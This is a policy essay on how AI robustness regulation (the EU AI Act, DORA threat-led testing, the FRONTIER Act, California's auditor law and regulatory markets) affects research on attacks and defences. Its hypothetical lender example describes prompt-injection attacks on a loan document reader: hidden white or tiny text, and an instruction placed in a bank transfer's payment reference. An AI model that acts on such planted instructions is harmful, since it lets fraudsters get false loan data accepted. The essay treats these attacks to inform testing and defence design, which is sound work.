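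How much other researchers gain from any of these reports depends largely on what the company redacts. They lose little if it removes the exact wording of a jailbreak but still explains what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attack took and why the defence failed. If the company removes those details too, readers learn only whether the evaluator was satisfied or worried, and a team at another company has nothing it can test on its own model.

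## Rule designs that keep compliance and research aligned

When lawmakers write a robustness requirement, they decide whether to prescribe measures or results, how strong an attacker to assume, who tests, who pays, and what testers may publish. The rules on publication partly determine how much one company learns from attacks on another.

### Procedures or results

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes between rules that prescribe measures, rules that require a result but leave the method open, and rules that make a company assess its own risks and follow its own plan. The AI Act combines these types. Article 9 requires a plan for managing risk, while Article 15 requires resilience to attack but sets no numerical threshold.

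Prescribed measures become outdated, as the password rules for US tax data did. If a rule requires a lender to use adversarial training, the lender has no legal reason to pay for anything better. A rule that instead allows at most 5% of attacks to succeed lets the lender use any defence that meets that limit, which gives it a reason to buy a cheaper one from a researcher.

Results are hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill that was pending in a House committee in September according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, illustrates the problem. Outside verifiers would check whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section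 Summary* (2026). Two competent verifiers could reach opposite answers, and the developer would have an incentive to prefer the more favourable one.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission is to encourage better benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas machine-learning research mostly tests models. The lender can learn little about its document reader from a published attack success rate for a language model, because the whole system also includes a text filter and a loan officer who reads the summaries. A rule that specified a result whole systems must achieve would therefore create demand for research on how to measure that result.

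### The attacker a rule assumes

A fixed list of attacks encourages developers to tune their defences to it. A rule can instead describe the attacker and leave the tester to find the attacks. For the lender, it might specify someone who knows which filters the document reader uses, can submit 300 applications, and has four weeks and a budget of €20,000.

The attack budget matters because a company that chose its own could pick one that makes its system look stronger than it is. Even Gemini 4 Argon looked much weaker once Google DeepMind's attackers had more tries.

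One way to set the testing budget is to estimate how much an attack is worth to the attacker. A fraud ring that expects €10,000 from each of 20 bad loans could spend up to €200,000 on finding a way past the lender's filter. Testers can spend much less if the lender shows them how the filter works, which the ring would have to work out itself.

Setting the budget in money also makes the rule stricter over time, because €20,000 buys a stronger automated attacker each year. This sustains demand for new defences without changes to the rule, but an unchanged system may pass one year and fail the next.

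### Threat-led testing in European finance

The EU already requires something similar of its largest financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 (ECB, 2025), hired testers imitate the attackers a firm is most likely to face. Article 26 requires these threat-led penetration tests at least every three years on the live systems behind critical services, though authorities can change the frequency (European Union, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022).

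The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They cover systemically important banks, the largest insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, among others. The lender would probably be too small to be covered.

A test starts when the bank sets up a small control team, which keeps the test secret from the staff who defend the systems. An outside firm spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and how. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that one strong barrier does not hide the weaknesses behind it. Afterwards, testers and defenders replay the attack together and try variations. The bank then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan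 for fixing them.

At the end, the authority certifies only that the test followed the rules. A bank therefore doesn't fail if the testers break in, so it has less reason to hire lenient ones than the online shops did when they needed a clean scan. The authority also takes part in every phase and checks the choice of testers. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must use external testers.

No one seems to have measured how these tests affect research, but a related exercise shows that scrutiny can change spending. The ECB assessed how 109 large banks would keep operating and recover after a severe cyberattack. It imposed no extra capital requirements and published no individual results, yet cybersecurity spending rose by an average of 45%, and by 81% at banks that had underinvested, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026). Banks under lighter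 scrutiny did not change significantly.

This fits the underinvestment model, though supervisors probably looked hardest at the banks with the most to fix, which may explain part of the difference. Spending is also not a measure of research. Payments to outside technology suppliers fell by about half while spending on services within banking groups rose by 24%, so specialist firms that might sell one invention to many banks may have gained little.

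DORA has two gaps as a model for AI rules. The tactics it describes, such as gathering information on a target and moving between compromised servers, come from ordinary hacking, so a bank could complete a test without anyone attacking its machine-learning models. It also forbids testers to disclose results without authorisation. The authorities' test teams collect lessons from earlier tests, but university researchers cannot read those lessons.

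### Hidden tests and delayed publication

Keeping a test secret prevents a company from tuning its system to it, but the test rarely stays secret for long. When a tester sends a hidden attack to the lender's document reader, the attack ends up in the lender's logs, and the lender can train against it. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by barring signatories from training on evaluators' inputs without permission.

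Rotating the tests would let outsiders judge them. An authority could keep 600 attacks hidden, and each year publish 200 of them with the results and replace them with new ones. Companies would always face attacks they had not seen, and researchers could study each attack within three years. The authority would have to pay people to invent 200 good attacks a year, which is itself research.

Findings from individual tests need a similar compromise. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would publish their annual audit reports with sensitive parts removed. California's SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which must report to the state each year on their methods. If they redact anything, they must explain why in any published version and keep the full text for five years. Researchers can then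 learn from the explanation what kind of detail is missing.

A publication delay should run from the day a fix is available, but with a fixed maximum. Otherwise, a company could suppress an embarrassing finding indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield wanted regulation to attract the kind of money and talent that AI development attracts. They noted that Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's total budget was about $6 billion.

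In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and every company covered by the rule must hire one. The regulator decides how its clients will reach those outcomes and can require particular techniques, inspect data or impose fines. The government checks the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. Their later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes the private regulator's job as translating the government's outcomes into technical requirements.

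Their example is adversarial robustness in commercial drones, whose vision models an attacker can fool with altered inputs. An agency might limit how often attacks succeed once the drones are in use. A private regulator would then invest in ways to test drone models and keep some types of attack hidden from its clients for use in tests. It could also help clients with adversarial training and mathematical verification.

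Competition between regulators is supposed to drive the research. Adversarial training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its job, so a regulator that finds a cheaper method with fewer side effects should win clients, if the clients' drones still meet the target. Clark and Hadfield hoped that safety engineers would leave AI companies to found these regulatory firms. To keep the market competitive, the government could cap each regulator's market share and require regulators to hand over a client's test sets and results when the client switches.

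The proposed measure, counting successful attacks on systems in use, works only for attacks that are common and easy to notice. A drone fleet that nobody has attacked would have a perfect record, even if it were vulnerable. For rare or hidden attacks, the government would have to stage them itself, which Clark and Hadfield also suggest.

A greater danger is that regulators compete on leniency. Clark and Hadfield's main warning comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. From the 1970s, bond issuers paid for the ratings, and financial rules made good ratings valuable to them. After withdrawn ratings damaged its reputation, the agency S&P won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its rivals. The government could not credibly threaten to strike agencies off because too many rules depended on their ratings, and US law largely protected them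 from lawsuits.

An early draft of the FRONTIER Act repeated part of this arrangement by giving verifiers a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The published summary of the later bill doesn't list one.

Other schemes have had different problems. US aviation authorities let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification of its aircraft. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 such people at manufacturers and reviewed the work of nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed. Lawyers in England and Wales have had several approved regulators since a 2007 reform, but switching between them is so hard that the regulators have changed their methods little. An international programme for auditing medical devices, in which governments audit the private auditors, looks more promising. Participation rose from 222 to 2,711 manufacturers in about 20 months,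 but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the programme worked.

These cases show that when companies can easily switch regulators, regulators are pushed to innovate, but companies can also leave a strict regulator for a lax one. The outcome depends on how well the government notices lax regulators and how it pays the good ones.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model the problem of paying private regulators. Suppose careful inspection costs a regulator 1, while careless inspection costs nothing and finds nothing. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have, and behave safely only if it is careful. If the government pays a bounty of 2 for each unsafe company caught, the careful regulator earns no bounties because its clients behave safely. It loses 1 while the careless regulator breaks even, so nobody invests in better tests.

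Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. With a payment of 2, a careful regulator earns 1, while a careless one earns nothing if the government discovers its misses. If the government discovers only a share q of misses, the careless regulator expects to earn 2(1 − q), so careful inspection earns more only when q is above one half. Private regulation still requires a government that can find flaws itself.

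Another remedy is to take the choice of tester away from the company. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran an experiment on environmental auditors, whom factories normally chose and paid. The regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to check some readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment would weaken the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield rely on, though testers could still compete for licences.

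American states have begun to adopt parts of the model. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May in which the state sets safety goals and approved organisations compete to develop the tests, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for the idea. Illinois sets no such goals, but from 2028 it will require its largest AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether a company followed its own safety plan.

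California's system is voluntary too. Companies may pay their verifier, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A verifier that never reports problems may still get more repeat business. In court, an audit is relevant to a claim that an AI system caused harm, but not conclusive.

### One lender under three rules

Suppose the lender has a three-person security team, which gives it 36 person-months a year. Hidden instructions in bank statements currently fool its document reader in 30% of published attacks and 70% of adaptive ones. These figures are invented.

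Under a checklist rule, the lender must have an input filter, a testing policy, logs and a dozen other measures. The team buys the cheapest filter that satisfies the rule and spends 8 person-months gathering documents. The rule doesn't require anyone to find out whether the filter works. If a team member reports that it doesn't, the report creates a record of a known flaw and brings the lender no closer to compliance.

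An outcome rule with a fixed test might allow at most 5% of a published set of 600 attacks to succeed. A team runs the set and finds that the successful attacks use white text or tiny print. It writes detectors for both, and the success rate drops to 2%. It also discovers a new trick with fonts, which takes a month to understand. An attacker who knows about the detectors can still put an instruction in the payment reference of a bank transfer, in ordinary black text that the reader has to process.

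Under an outcome rule with independent adaptive testing, the limit is also 5%, but outside testers know the defences and have ten weeks. They find the payment-reference trick in the third week. The trick uses visible text, which a hidden-text detector can't catch, so the team compares several redesigns. It chooses one in which a model copies only dates and amounts into fixed fields, ordinary code checks them, and the model that writes the summary never receives the original statement. When the testers return, they get false amounts accepted in 4% of attempts. They publish the method 90 days after the fix.

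| Rule | Person-months of compliance work | Of which produced new knowledge | Published attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | What other lenders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 8 | 0 | 20% | 70% | Nothing |
| Fixed test | 10 | 1 | 2% | 65% | A trick with fonts, if the lender publishes it |
| Independent adaptive test | 16 | 10 | 3% | 4% | The attack and the redesign |

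By the staff-time formula, the checklist displaces 8 person-months of research, the fixed test 9 and the adaptive test 6. The adaptive test takes the most staff time but displaces the least research because most of that time is spent on research. If only 6 of its 16 person-months had produced new knowledge, it would have displaced 10, the most of the three.

The adaptive rule also gives the team a reason to look for its own flaws before the testers arrive, since the testers will probably find them anyway. But the rule would lose its whole advantage if the lender could hire a firm that ran the 600 published attacks and called the result adaptive.

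### Research exemptions and sandboxes

A law can also protect research by exempting it. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A doctoral student can therefore build a copy of a credit scorer, poison its training data and publish the results without documenting compliance with Article 15.

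The exemptions have limits:

- A university that hands its hardened scorer to a lender can no longer claim that research was the sole purpose.
- Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which is often where realistic attacks are easiest to study. The Act has a separate procedure for such tests of high-risk systems, generally with an approved plan and the consent of the people involved. It is meant for the companies that provide the systems, not for outsiders.
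- Neither exemption gives anyone permission to attack a system that belongs to someone else, which is why safe harbours matter.

The two exemptions do the public little harm, though a company might call a commercial pilot "research" to postpone its duties. They also do not help defence work on a system already in use, where a company's specialists may be busiest with compliance.

The authority supervising a regulatory sandbox often offers some relief from penalties. Clark and Hadfield note that a sandbox also lets regulators learn about a technology before they write rules for it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The company can also use the authority's final report as evidence of compliance.

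This could make companies less afraid to look for flaws. The lender could have its new document reader attacked in a sandbox with less risk that each finding would lead to a fine. But the final report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose system failed badly is the least likely to agree. Making publication of the attack methods a condition of entry would make sandboxes a source of shared knowledge, but it would also put some companies off.

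### Credit for published research

The AI Act gives companies no credit towards compliance for publishing research, and the nearest provisions credit other things. California's law requires the state to accept earlier audits that meet the law's requirements. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls this a significant cost saving, though auditors still have to check for gaps. The Code of Practice's recital on providers' own methods rewards efficiency.

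A lawmaker could also let the authority excuse the lender from repeating that part of the test for two years if the lender published its redesign and the test results, and an outside team reproduced them. This would offset some of the staff time spent on compliance and give the lender a reason to share what it had learned.

Companies would publish whatever was easiest to write if outside reproduction were not required. The credit would also have to be worth more to them than keeping the defence secret. The scheme would need officials who can judge research, and such officials are scarce. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

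### Public funding

Governments can also pay for research directly, as the UK does through its alignment programme. In the United States, a draft federal bill would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from fiscal 2027 to 2029, about ten times its current funding, according to ArcaMax. The bill would let the centre pay technical experts more than usual, but the centre's powers would end three years after enactment.

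Grants and compliance obligations address different causes of underinvestment. Rivals can copy a published defence, but a grant has already paid the inventor for the work. It doesn't give a lender a reason to install the defence, because other people still bear most of the harm from an attack. An obligation does, but it may lead to secret or superficial work. Grants also spare companies the paperwork, though grant-funded projects hire from the same small group of specialists as companies do.

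Public funding seems the better tool for developing new attacks and new ways of measuring robustness, since no single company can profit from them. The government could combine funding with an obligation by paying for a cryptography-style competition and then accepting the winning method as evidence of compliance.

### Uncertainty, cost and the shortage of testers

Companies mainly object to adaptive testing because they cannot know in advance whether they comply. The result depends partly on who attacks, so two identical systems could get different verdicts. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the federal draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

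Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by setting the attacker's budget for a fixed period. The Code's chairs, for example, suggested reviewing its safety chapter about every two years. Lawmakers can also follow DORA by requiring companies to undergo a test and repair what it finds, with penalties only for failing to repair. This is a weaker duty than withstanding attack, and a flawed system may stay in use while its developer repairs it. But the rule removes much of the incentive to look for a lenient tester.

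The cost of testing is a harder problem for small companies. DORA requires a test manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. If three people attack for 12 weeks at €1,500 a day each, the fee is €270,000, not counting the bank's own staff. To limit the cost, DORA requires these tests from only a small share of financial firms.

Small companies could also share the cost of testing, because many of them use the same AI product. If 50 lenders buy one document reader, a single test at the software company could cover them all for about €5,400 each. DORA already allows a limited form of pooled testing. Each lender would still have to check its own settings, since a weak configuration can make a secure product vulnerable.

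Publishing attacks is also risky. A paper on the payment-reference trick would help every fraud ring whose target had not yet changed its system. Software makers can usually send out a patch, but a flaw in a language model may persist until the next model. Testers could publish how an attack works and withhold working examples, though this trick is so simple that explaining it would be enough for others to use it. A longer delay would sometimes be right, and an official, not the affected company, should decide when.

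The shortage of qualified testers may be the hardest problem. The Illinois law is the only one in the United States that requires outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that the profession needed to do these audits does not yet exist. Large accounting firms know how to audit and can hire technical talent, but they still have to develop an auditing method that incorporates expertise in frontier models and meets professional standards. Specialist evaluators have the expertise, but many have research ties to the developers. Testing also needs computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR investigation used $400,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for model use, and that OpenAI paid for the credits.

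If 1,000 companies each needed a DORA-style test every three years, testers would run about 333 tests a year. At 36 person-weeks per test, the attack phase alone would take about 12,000 person-weeks a year, or full-time work for roughly 260 experienced people. That is more than twice the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Automated attackers should reduce the number of people needed, but someone still has to direct them and check the results. DORA lets firms hire less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances, and under a broad AI rule the exception could quickly become normal. It would be safer to require adaptive testing first for systems whose failure would harm many people, allow a fixed set of attacks for the rest, and extend the requirement as more people learn to do adaptive testing.
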